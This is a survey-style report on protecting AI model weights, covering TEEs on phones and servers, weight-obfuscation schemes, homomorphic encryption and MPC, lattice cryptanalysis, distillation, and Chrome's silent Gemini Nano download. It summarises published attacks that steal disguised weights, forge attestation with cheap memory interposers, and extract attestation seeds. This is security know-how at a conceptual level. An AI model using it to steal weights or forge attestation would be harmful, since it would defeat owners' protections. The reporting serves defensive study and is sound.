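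*TZ-LLM* reduces the startup delay by loading the weights in the order the model needs them, so the processor can work on the early layers while later ones are still arriving. If the phone has room, it also keeps some of the early weights in secure memory between requests. To share the NPU, *TZ-LLM* splits the driver in two. A secure driver of about 1,000 lines only starts protected jobs, and the ordinary driver outside the TEE handles scheduling and power management. The full driver and the parts of the operating system it relies on come to about 60,000 lines, and moving all of that into the TEE would have exposed the weights to many more potential bugs.

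The protection caused a fairly small slowdown. Compared with an unprotected version that loaded its weights in the same way, *TZ-LLM* took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average to produce the first token, depending on the model and the test, and generated later tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. *TZ-LLM* produced the first token in 76% to 91% less time than a simple TEE version without the new loading method or the NPU.

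These results come from a prototype on a development board, and its designers call their evaluation preliminary. An app developer could not adopt the design independently, because it changes the phone's secure operating system and drivers. Still, the results suggest that speed is no longer a good reason for a phone maker to leave a language model unprotected.

### Sending disguised weights outside

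Many researchers have instead kept a small part of the model in the TEE and sent the heavy computation to an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) or NPU. An early design, DarkneTZ, protected some layers and left the others exposed. Later designs disguise the weights before sending them to the GPU or NPU. Unlike the software-only obfuscation in phone apps, these designs keep the information needed to undo the disguise inside the TEE.

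Nearly all the work in a language model consists of multiplying an input *X* by a grid of weights *W*. To keep *W* secret, the TEE can add a grid of random numbers *R*, called a mask, and release only *W* + *R*. The outside processor computes

*X*(*W* + *R*) = *XW* + *XR*,

and the TEE subtracts *XR* to get the right answer.

But the TEE has to compute *XR* itself. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying one token's input by it takes 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, multiplications. If *R* is a full grid of independent random numbers, it hides *W* very well, but computing *XR* takes just as many multiplications as computing *XW*, so the TEE saves no work by sending the computation out.

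A cheaper mask has a simpler structure. The TEE can pick two thin random grids, *A* and *B*, each with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and set *R* = *AB*<sup>T</sup>, where the T means that *B* is turned on its side. This is called a rank-16 mask. The TEE multiplies *X* by *A* and then multiplies the short result by *B*<sup>T</sup>, which takes

4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072

multiplications, or 1/128 of the original work.

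The saving makes the weights less secret. Each column of *W* is a list of 4,096 numbers, which define an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A rank-16 mask can shift these arrows in only 16 of those dimensions and leaves the weights unmasked in the other 4,080.

### A weakness in several schemes at once

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that this was a general problem. They examined seven published schemes and found that all of them disguised weights with some selection from four cheap operations: altering a few of the numbers, adding a low-rank mask, rescaling the columns and shuffling the columns. They also proved that any affordable combination of the four, in any order, comes down to one formula,

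(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π,

in which *S* changes a few entries, *L* is the low-rank mask, *D* rescales and Π shuffles. So a designer who piles up more of these operations never gets beyond this formula, and it leaves the directions of the columns largely visible.

In September 2026 they reported an attack on the formula itself, which also worked against the individual schemes, including ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO, all published at leading conferences the year before. They tested it on four models with 86 million to 1.5 billion parameters: BERT-Base, the image model ViT-Base and two sizes of Qwen2.5. For each model, they measured how accurately the stolen copy did the original's job, such as judging whether a film review was favourable.

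| What the attacker had to work from | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| The real weights, with no protection | 91.1% |
| Weights disguised by LoRO | 90.6% |
| Weights disguised by TSQP | 90.5% |
| Weights disguised by ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| No weights from the protected model | 62.5% |

By this measure the disguises protected almost nothing. They did stop a naive thief, because someone who tried to restore the disguised weights by training them did worse than someone who ignored those weights.

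Each protected model in these tests was adapted from a public one, and the attacker had that public model and a small amount of labelled data, at most 1% of the original training set. These conditions are realistic for many phone apps, but the results don't cover a model that its owner trained from scratch. Each accuracy test was also run only once, although the gap between 90% and 62% is too wide and too consistent to be due to chance.

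Several schemes change their disguise regularly, as a company changes its passwords. Zhou and colleagues found that, contrary to normal security advice, changing it more often can make theft easier, because each new disguise gives the attacker another view of the same weights.

They proposed a replacement that also mixes the columns and rows together. It ran about as fast as ArrowCloak, and copies made by attacking it averaged 62.2%, about what an attacker could achieve without the disguised weights. In one of the nine tests, though, the copy reached 67%, compared with 51% for such an attacker. They had tried only their existing attack, without adapting it to the new disguise, and wrote that they "do not claim the universal security" of the design.

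Their caution seems right given the history. The ArrowCloak and LoRO teams had each broken earlier schemes before proposing their own, and both replacements lasted about a year. This field fits Doctorow's version of Schneier's Law, that anyone can design a system they can't break themselves.

Disguising weights may not even save much time. In Zhou and colleagues' measurements, one block of BERT protected by ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds to run. The GPU accounted for about 6 milliseconds of that, while moving data in and out of the TEE and undoing the disguise took about 850. A company could surely speed up their simple prototype, but the imbalance is very large.

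### Amulet's stronger claim

Amulet, the system that Mao and colleagues built, avoids most of this traffic and uses full random grids. It can afford them because the TEE does not remove the disguise after each step. It multiplies the input by random matrices *P* and *Q*<sub>0</sub>, and stores the first layer's weights as *Q*<sub>0</sub><sup>−1</sup>*WQ*<sub>1</sub>. The GPU then computes

(*PXQ*<sub>0</sub>) × (*Q*<sub>0</sub><sup>−1</sup>*WQ*<sub>1</sub>) = *P*(*XW*)*Q*<sub>1</sub>.

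The two copies of *Q*<sub>0</sub> cancel, and the result is in the disguised form that the next layer takes as input. The TEE acts only twice per request, once to disguise the input and once to recover the answer, however large the model is.

Mao and colleagues state that, in this design, the mutual information between the original weights and everything the attacker observes is zero. If so, even an attacker with unlimited computing power could not use the disguised weights to improve a guess at the real ones. None of the schemes that Zhou and colleagues broke came with a comparable guarantee.

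On a laptop, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as the same models running unprotected on the GPU, though it was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything inside SGX. The multiplications shown above add no delay. The slowdown comes from the steps between them, such as setting negative numbers to zero, which need several extra multiplications to work on disguised values. Amulet also tripled the size of the larger image models. The timings leave out the work of preparing fresh random numbers in the TEE for each request, which took about 0.7 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model. A device could do that work while idle.

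The security claim is probably too strong as stated. In the smallest case, *W* is a single number, and the TEE multiplies it by one random number between −1 and 1 and divides it by another. If the true weight is 50, there is a 25% chance that the disguised value will be larger than 100, ignoring its sign. If the true weight is 0.5, the chance is only 0.25%. An attacker who sees a large value therefore learns something about the weight. For large grids, the leak might reveal little more than the overall scale of the weights, which would hardly help a thief. The proof also treats the random matrices as independent, but in language models the design has to use the same matrix at both ends of each attention block, the part that relates words to one another.

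None of this shows that anyone can steal a model from Amulet. Zhou and colleagues did not test it, and its full random grids lack the weakness they found. But other researchers need to check Amulet's guarantee before a developer relies on it.

### Models on other people's servers

Data-centre processors have much larger TEEs than phones do, and running programs in them is called confidential computing. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a shared server. Companies usually use them to stop a cloud provider from reading their data on a rented server.

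Nvidia added a similar mode to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which matters for AI because large models run mainly on GPUs. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), users can switch the mode on without changing their AI programs, but Nvidia has published so little about the design that outside researchers struggle to analyse it. Attestation covers both the processor and the GPU. Intel describes a service that checks the processor's report itself and sends the GPU's report to Nvidia to check.

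The same technology lets a developer put a valuable model in a customer's building. Google, for example, lets customers run its Gemini models in their own data centres, on Nvidia machines with confidential computing. This suits banks and governments that won't send their data to an outside company, but Google doesn't want them to have the weights. The file therefore has to be hidden from the owner of the machine, as with a model on a phone, except that Gemini is worth far more and the owner may employ engineers.

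### Physical attacks for under $1,000

In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on server TEEs, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail also worked on DDR5, the type in current servers, and affected Intel's and AMD's latest designs.

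The processor encrypts the data it writes to this memory, so an interposer sees only scrambled data. But *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to a weakness in that encryption. If the processor writes the same data to the same place twice, the scrambled version is the same both times. An observer without the key can therefore recognise repeated values and, with enough of them, work out secrets.

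Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster*, a short summary of their TEE.fail attack, that they extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. With that key they could sign false reports for any computer. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI programs with no TEE protection.

This undermines the whole sequence that starts with attestation. A customer with a stolen attestation key could get the key to the model without extracting anything from a TEE. An ordinary program could send the developer a forged report, and the developer's server would reply with the model's key.

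Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. That is within the budget of RAND's lowest class of attacker, although developing the attack took far more skill than RAND assumes for that class. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a press account describing it as a three-minute attack. Getting into the server room and taking over the operating system is hard for an outsider, but the server's owner can do both at any time.

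### What the chip makers replied

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that its technology is not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigation. AMD made an exception in December 2025, when it released updates for a different flaw that required physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, though it noted that this flaw was also out of scope.

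Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory, so software cannot fix the weakness behind TEE.fail. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because they encrypted the same data differently on every write. But they could protect only 512 MB of memory this way, too little for a large AI model, and Intel gave up the extra security to reach 1 TB on servers.

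The chip makers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who fears a hacker or a dishonest administrator more than someone tampering with hardware in a guarded building. It is much less reassuring for a developer whose model sits in a customer's building, because the customer who guards the hardware could also be the thief. Chuang and colleagues report that some TEE users now check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors known to be in safe places. These remedies also depend on the developer trusting whoever runs the building. A large bank would risk its reputation and a lawsuit by attacking Gemini, and that risk may protect the model better than the chip does.

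Phones have had less of this kind of testing. TEE.fail is an attack on servers, and phone makers often stack the memory directly on the processor, which makes the wiring between them hard to reach. But if a phone's memory is not encrypted, anyone who did reach the wiring could read the model's weights.

### Attacks without touching the machine

In 2026 researchers showed that software alone could break some server TEEs, so keeping the servers in a locked building is not always enough. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that interferes with how the processor routes data to memory during startup. The attack worked every time the researchers tried it, and a malicious cloud provider could use it to read and change everything in a protected virtual machine and to forge attestation reports.

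*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a deeper attack, but on older chips, AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attack uses only software to extract the secret seed from which a Milan chip derives its attestation keys. The seed is built into the chip, so an update cannot replace it, and a server whose seed has been extracted can keep producing convincing attestation reports. A developer can respond by refusing to send models to Milan machines, but only because attestation lets the developer choose which machines receive them.

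Intel's TDX had a milder problem. TDXRay, an attack by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, lets a malicious cloud provider infer secrets from a protected program's pattern of memory use. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance on side channels. Model weights are probably less exposed to this leak than users' prompts are, because most models read their weights in much the same order whatever the values are.

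## Can cryptography alone protect a model that other people use?

Ordinary encryption protects a model file very well as long as nobody needs to run the model. A developer can encrypt the weights with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2001, and store them on a rented server. A thief who copies the file but not the key cannot use it. Few ciphers have received as much scrutiny as AES. Researchers also attack weakened versions to gauge the full cipher's security margin, and Anthropic reports that its Mythos model improved one of those attacks.

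Sending the file is slightly harder, because sender and receiver must first agree on a key. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. As a remedy, they support a faster move to NIST's post-quantum standards, which replace the methods for agreeing on keys and signing messages, but not ciphers such as AES.

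Encrypting a model file doesn't protect it once someone without the key has to run the model. Secure chips address this problem in hardware, and cryptographers have looked for ways to solve it with mathematics alone.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version shows how this can work. Suppose a user chooses the secret key 10,001. To encrypt 3, the user adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of the key:

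3 + 40 + 52 × 10,001 = 520,095.

Encrypting 2 in the same way might give 2 + 60 + 17 × 10,001 = 170,079. A server that doesn't know the key multiplies the two encrypted numbers and returns 88,457,237,505. The user divides this by 10,001, gets a remainder of 2,666, and takes the last digit, 6, which is 3 × 2. Addition works too. The sum of the encrypted numbers leaves a remainder of 105, and its last digit, 5, is 3 + 2.

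The random padding limits how many multiplications the server can do. It made the remainders 43 and 62, and multiplying them gave 2,666. If the server multiplied by the encrypted 3 again, the result would exceed the key and the last digit would come out wrong. Real schemes therefore need a step called bootstrapping, which makes room for more multiplications without decrypting anything. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) measured 0.37 seconds for one bootstrap on an Nvidia H100 GPU, roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication. Reading a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B takes 5,890 bootstraps in *Cerium* (2025), a system that spreads the work over several GPUs. The schemes also have to approximate the model's other operations, such as division, with sums and products.

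Most of this research protects the user's data. The user encrypts the prompt, keeps the key, and can go offline until the encrypted answer is ready. The server has the weights in readable form. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who released an open-source system for running Llama-3-8B this way, state explicitly that it does not protect the weights. As with any API, the model is safe from the user only to the extent that the server keeps it from them.

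A developer could encrypt the weights instead. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes this option for a server that the model's owner does not trust. The user's own computer could also run the encrypted model without decrypting it, but the answer would come out encrypted under the developer's key. A user with that key could decrypt the weights too, so the developer would have to keep it and stay online to decrypt every answer. A dishonest user could then submit a piece of the encrypted weights as if it were an answer.

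### How slow it is

Encrypted language models are quickly getting faster. *Cachemir* (2026) speeds up the generation of later tokens by saving earlier work in encrypted form, and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automatically plans how to divide the work among GPUs.

| System | Task | Time under encryption |
|---|---|---|
| *Cerium*, December 2025 | Llama-3-8B, first token after a 128-token prompt | 241 s on one B200 GPU, 43 s on eight |
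| *Cachemir*, February 2026 | Llama-3-8B, one token | less than 100 s |
| Fan and colleagues, September 2026 | Llama-3-8B, processing a 128-token prompt | 366 s on one H100 |
| Kanpak and Unat, October 2026 | GPT-2 small, a complete answer | 4,630 s for the prompt, then 544 s per token, on one H100 |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama-3-8B, processing a 128-token prompt | 94.5 s on one H100, 25.3 s on eight |

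In the *Cerium* tests, Llama-3-8B produced its first token in 0.02 seconds without encryption, so encryption made it about 12,000 times slower on one GPU. The rows are only roughly comparable because the systems differ in method and hardware.

Kanpak and Unat's figures are the most realistic for a user who wants to send a prompt and leave, because their server also picks each token under encryption. In their setup, GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, would take around 21 hours to write a 100-word answer (about 130 tokens). Keeping the user online to pick the tokens would have saved only about 2% of the server's time.

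*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concluded that trusted execution environments (TEEs) were the only practical protection for running language models. That still holds for conversation, because a TEE usually reduces speed by only a fraction, while cryptography alone makes the model thousands of times slower. Cryptography alone might be fast enough for an overnight job on a few confidential documents.

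### Splitting the secret between several parties

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties calculate something together without showing one another their data. It often starts by splitting each number into random shares. To share the weight 7, for instance, one party could hold 62 and the other 45. These add up to 107, and keeping only the last two digits gives 7. Neither share reveals anything by itself. To add two shared numbers, each party adds its own shares, but to multiply them the parties have to exchange messages, and running a language model requires constant multiplication.

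A cryptographic protocol between the user and the developer can keep both the prompt and the weights secret. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the user gets the answer without seeing the weights and the server never learns the prompt. Such systems often use homomorphic encryption for the large multiplications and secure multi-party computation (MPC) for the rest. *ROSETTA* (2026), a recent design of this kind, treats the model's architecture as public and assumes that both sides follow the protocol, even if they try to learn more from what they see. A customer who wants to copy the model might instead break the protocol by sending deliberately malformed messages.

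In another arrangement, the user splits the prompt into two shares and sends them to separate servers, run by organisations that promise not to pool them. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) is 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than the best earlier system of this type on BERT and GPT-style models. It hides the prompt but treats the weights as public unless the developer splits those too.

There are fewer published speeds for larger models. *From Models to Services* (2026) found that most tests of cryptographic inference stop at models the size of BERT, whose basic version has about 110 million parameters. It cites about five minutes per token for PUMA, an earlier three-party system and the first tested on a model with 7 billion parameters.

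| Method | Are the weights hidden? | Is the user's input hidden? | Who holds the secret, and who stays online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption of the prompt | Not from the server | Yes, from the server | The user holds the key and can go offline; the server does the work |
| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | Yes, from whoever runs the model | Not from whoever runs the model, unless also encrypted | The developer holds the key and must decrypt each answer |
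| Two-party MPC | Yes, from the user | Yes, from the developer | Each side holds shares, and both stay online |
| MPC between separate servers | Only if the developer splits them too | Yes, unless the servers collude | Each server holds shares and stays online; the user can leave |

Every method in the table that hides the weights from the user therefore needs another party to take part in each request. So these methods are useful for private cloud services, but they can't replace the model file on a phone that has to work offline.

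### Scrambling the program itself

A developer who wants to hand over a model and have no further involvement needs obfuscation with a guarantee. Cryptographers call the ideal form virtual black-box obfuscation. An obfuscated program meets this standard if someone who can study every line of it can learn nothing more than they could by sending inputs to the original program and seeing the outputs.

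Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved in 2001, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, that no method can scramble every program so that its code reveals nothing beyond what its outputs reveal. Their proof builds programs that reveal something extra however well they are scrambled. It uses a program that contains two long random numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns *b* if its input is *a* and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only send inputs will practically never guess *a*, so to them the program looks just like one that always returns 0.

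A second program takes another program as its input, runs it on *a*, and returns 1 if the result is *b*. Anyone who has the code of both programs can feed the first to the second and get 1, which proves that the first does not always return 0. Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because they don't need to understand either program. Someone without the code has nothing to feed in. Barak and colleagues then combined the two programs into one.

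The proof rules out a general tool that a developer could trust to obfuscate any program perfectly. But the programs used in the proof are contrived, and it leaves open whether some particular neural network could be perfectly obfuscated.

The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. For a model, this would hide which of many equivalent sets of weights the developer had used. The obfuscated file could still reveal something useful about the weights. But Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 that, for programs of a given size, indistinguishability obfuscation hides as much as any obfuscation can.

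For years nobody knew whether even this was possible. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate in 2013, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction based on assumptions that cryptographers had already studied. Implementations are far behind the theory. In 2017 Shai Halevi and three colleagues obfuscated a simplified kind of program with an 80-bit input and just over 100 internal states, and they did not expect the methods of the time to go much further. Eighty bits is about ten letters of text, and a small language model multiplies by billions of weights for each token. Nobody seems to have published an implementation that works at close to that scale.

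Even a working obfuscator would not stop piracy, because a thief could copy the scrambled program and run it, as with the obfuscated phone models. But the obfuscator would probably make the model hard to retrain for other purposes.

### The lattice results of November 2026

The homomorphic encryption in these systems uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its security depends on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors, in which an attacker tries to recover a secret list of numbers from many equations that are all slightly wrong. Practical schemes use a structured version, Ring-LWE, in which one short list of numbers stands in for a large table. This saves space and time but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

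On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its models, that exploits the pattern. It solves certain structured problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers had expected. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). According to this assessment, attacking even the smallest versions of NIST's lattice standards with the algorithm would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still impractical. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices.

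The reassurance does not carry over neatly to homomorphic encryption. CIRG gives the running time as roughly

*n*<sup>poly(*k*) log *n*</sup>,

where *n*, the degree, is the size of each structured component and *k*, the rank, is the number of components. NIST's two finished lattice standards keep *n* at 256 and add components to become more secure. Homomorphic encryption typically has a single component and a very large *n*. *Cerium*, *Cachemir* and Kanpak and Unat's system all use 65,536.

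The attack gains most in that direction. Suppose that attacking one component takes 2<sup>*c*(log<sub>2</sub> *n*)²</sup> steps, for some constant *c*. Doubling *n* from 32,768 to 65,536 raises (log<sub>2</sub> *n*)² from 225 to 256, so the exponent grows by about 14%. If the number of steps were exponential in *n*, the exponent would double. This compares only rates of growth, and the constant could still make the attack infeasible at every size in use.

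Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack needs an extremely large degree, far larger than those in the standards, which are at most 1,024. Whether a degree of 65,536 is large enough also depends on the size of the numbers and errors in the scheme. CIRG's assessment does not cover homomorphic encryption, and nobody seems to have published the answer. Homomorphic encryption seems more exposed to future improvements in attacks than the NIST standards are, but no one has shown that any scheme in use is weaker in practice.

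Before the paper was out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, expected the field to retreat to unstructured lattices, which need larger keys. In a later update, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, he pointed out that the attack's running time also rises exponentially with a power of the rank, so much depends on whether anyone can improve that part of the algorithm. The dependence on rank helps protect the NIST standards, but it gives much less protection to a scheme with one component. A retreat to unstructured lattices would also hurt homomorphic encryption more than the standards, because the ring structure lets it pack thousands of numbers into one encrypted block.

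A separate line of attack would not need a quantum computer. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) presents a derivation that begins with Ring-LWE with a secret of zeros and ones. The derivation, which ChatGPT wrote with much prompting, depends on a theorem from other recent preprints, and Smart does not claim a practical attack.

Anyone who broke the usual form of homomorphic encryption would get users' prompts and answers, including any they had recorded years before. They would not get the weights, which that form does not encrypt. MPC would be less affected because secret sharing does not need lattices, but two-party systems that use homomorphic encryption would also be vulnerable. Some proposals for indistinguishability obfuscation rely on lattices. Jain, Lin and Sahai later removed the lattice assumption from theirs, but their construction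 also uses elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer would break.

### Copying a model through its answers

All these methods aim to give the user correct outputs, and those outputs are enough to train another model. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* therefore leaves this kind of copying for some additional defence to prevent.

Anyone who can use a very simple model can work out its weights. If it multiplies its input by one hidden weight and returns 12 when the input is 4, the weight is 3. Large language models have billions of weights and normally return only words, so exact copying is much harder. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, but no other layers, for less than $20. They used details about probabilities that the API returned at the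 time.

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model, without trying to recover the teacher's weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, openly distilled its own R1 model in January 2025, using about 800,000 examples to train smaller open-weight models. One student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. The same starting model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, the method used for R1.

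So distillation can cheaply reproduce a large part of a skill. The student still has its own weights and architecture, and its developer needs a decent model to start from. The student may not acquire abilities that the questions didn't cover, or the teacher's safety training.

R1 also led to the best-known dispute about distillation. Later that month OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but gave no details. OpenAI's terms of use forbid distilling its models to build competitors. DeepSeek's researchers answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published their paper on R1 along with the reviewers' questions. They denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained answers written by those models. OpenAI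 repeated its accusation to a US House committee in February 2026. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without OpenAI's records, and some resemblance between the companies' models proves little because text from popular models is now so common online.

That same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three companies immediately answered reporters' requests for comment. The figures are Anthropic's own, and they do not measure how much any student model improved.

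Distillation is like recording a song as it plays. It copies what the customer is supposed to receive, so protecting the file doesn't prevent it. Burning a restricted song to CD and ripping it again worked for the same reason. But a recording captures the entire song in a few minutes, with a slight loss of quality, whereas a model can answer an unlimited number of questions, so a copyist can collect only a sample of its answers. The student model trained on that sample may answer new questions quite well but fail on some that the original can answer.

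A developer who runs the model on its own servers can at least watch for suspicious patterns of requests, a defence that record labels never had. Homomorphic encryption would weaken this defence because the developer could count the prompts but not read them, and so could not distinguish a student doing homework from a competitor collecting training data.

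## Do hidden files and legal threats cost AI companies trust?

Developers worry about what computer owners might do with a model file on their machines, while the owners worry that a company might put the file there without asking. The owners' worry led to a dispute over Google's Chrome browser in May 2026.

### The file in Chrome

Chrome can run Gemini Nano, a small language model, on the user's computer to detect scams or help write text. The model's weights take up about 4 GB. On 4 May Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist and privacy campaigner, complained in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* that Chrome was downloading the weights without permission.

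Hanff had set up a new Chrome profile on a Mac on 23 April so that a program could visit websites and check their privacy. Nobody typed or clicked anything in it. Six days later he found the 4 GB file. According to the Mac's own log of file changes, the model had arrived on 24 April in just under fifteen minutes. Hanff also cited Windows users who had deleted the file, only for Chrome to download it again.

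Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* confirmed part of this. Its reporter found the file on one Mac, deleted the folder, and saw the file return several minutes later. But a second Mac and a colleague's laptop did not have it. The file appeared on the reporter's personal laptop shortly after a Chrome update.

Google told Engadget that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, and that the model helped detect scams without sending data to the cloud. Chrome removes the model if the computer runs low on resources. Google added that in February it had begun giving users a switch in Chrome's settings that removes the model and stops further downloads.

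Engadget thought Hanff had missed this switch, because he had written that a deleted file would return unless the user changed Chrome's experimental settings, used tools for company administrators, or uninstalled the browser. His post does mention a settings section for on-device AI, but objects that Chrome turned it on together with the download. He later argued on That Privacy Guy that the switch appeared only after the model had arrived, and that the law requires companies to ask first. His evidence shows that one setting inside Chrome controlled both the switch and the download, but not which came first. The order makes little practical difference, because someone who has never heard of the file has no reason to look for a switch.

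The download was probably not new, since Chrome's scam detection, which uses the model, dates from May 2025 (9to5Google, 2026). Not all downloads had the same cause. According to heise online's *Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome*, Chrome fetches the model when a website first uses one of the browser's built-in AI functions. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* adds that a website can sometimes start the download just by checking whether the model is available, if the user's profile is new and scam detection is on. Hanff's profile was a day old and was being used to visit websites, so this may be what happened to him. But Chrome's records also listed a feature for downloading the model in the background, and in either case the user had not asked for the download.

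Hanff also estimated the climate cost. He assumed that sending 1 GB takes 0.06 kWh of electricity and that each kWh emits 0.25 kg of carbon dioxide, so one download emits

4 × 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.06 kg.

At 0.06 kg per computer, emissions for 500 million computers come to 30,000 tonnes. Google does not publish the number of downloads, and 500 million is the middle of Hanff's three guesses. A new European car emits about 0.06 kg in half a kilometre.

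### What changed afterwards

Hanff's main legal argument is based on the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. Hanff argues that Chrome works without the model. Google could reply that scam detection is part of the browser people chose to install. The case would then depend on which features a user requests by installing a browser.

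No regulator or court seems to have ruled on this question. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) describes talks with several technology companies, but they were about AI agents, personalised tools and model training, not hidden files or legal threats.

Google made some changes of its own, including a support page about the download. In June, Windows Report's *Google Is Testing a 'High-Engagement Signal' Trigger for Chrome's 4GB AI Model* described a proposed change to Chrome's code that would let the browser wait for signs that someone uses its AI features before downloading the model. Chrome would still not ask the user first, and the code for downloading the model unconditionally would remain. Kerns (2026) reported in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* that in August Google updated the support page to say that users needed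 about 20 GB of free space, although the model had not grown.

Google also made people more suspicious by deleting a promise from the settings, which had said that models run on the device "without sending your data to Google servers". It did so shortly before Hanff's first post became news or within days afterwards. Hanff wrote on That Privacy Guy that the promise must have been false, about to become false, or too risky for Google's lawyers. According to Ground News' *Chrome's 4GB AI Model Isn't New*, Google said that the new wording clarified how the functions for websites work, and that processing still happens only on the device. That is plausible, because a website that uses the model presumably sees the answer and can send it anywhere. But Google could have explained this in the settings instead of removing the promise.

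### Chrome's file and Sony BMG's discs

Chrome's file was neither a copy lock nor a rootkit. It did not restrict what users could do, and Chrome did not alter the operating system to hide it.

| | Sony BMG's discs | Chrome's Gemini Nano file |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | XCP's licence agreement did not mention the rootkit; MediaMax installed files even if the buyer refused | Chrome did not ask |
| Visibility | XCP hid its files even from the computer's administrator | In an ordinary file, but in a folder few users open, under a name few would recognise |
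| Removal | No uninstaller at first; the first web-based ones created new security holes | Chrome may replace a deleted file; a switch in the settings removes it and stops downloads |
| Security harm | Malicious programs used the rootkit to hide | No known attack |
| Purpose | Stopping buyers from copying songs | Running AI features, including scam detection |

The two cases are most similar on consent and differ most on security. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* does warn that any website with a secure connection can run the installed model without asking or telling the user. That could waste electricity or slow a computer down, but it is much less serious than letting an attacker take control of the computer.

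Android Authority argued that the model is neither spyware nor a virus, and that it protects privacy because the user's text can stay on the computer. That is a real benefit that Sony BMG's software never offered. But Hanff had already argued that the most visible AI feature in Chrome, an address bar button labelled "AI Mode", sends queries to Google's servers and does not use the local model. A user who knew about the 4 GB file could easily assume that AI Mode uses it.

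The remaining parallel is over who controls the user's computer. The security company Malwarebytes objected to Chrome's download by saying "Your device is yours", and Stewart Baker had made a similar point to copyright owners in 2005. Google had a better reason than Sony BMG for installing its software, but it didn't ask users first, even though a good reason would have made asking easier.

### The complaint about Claude Desktop

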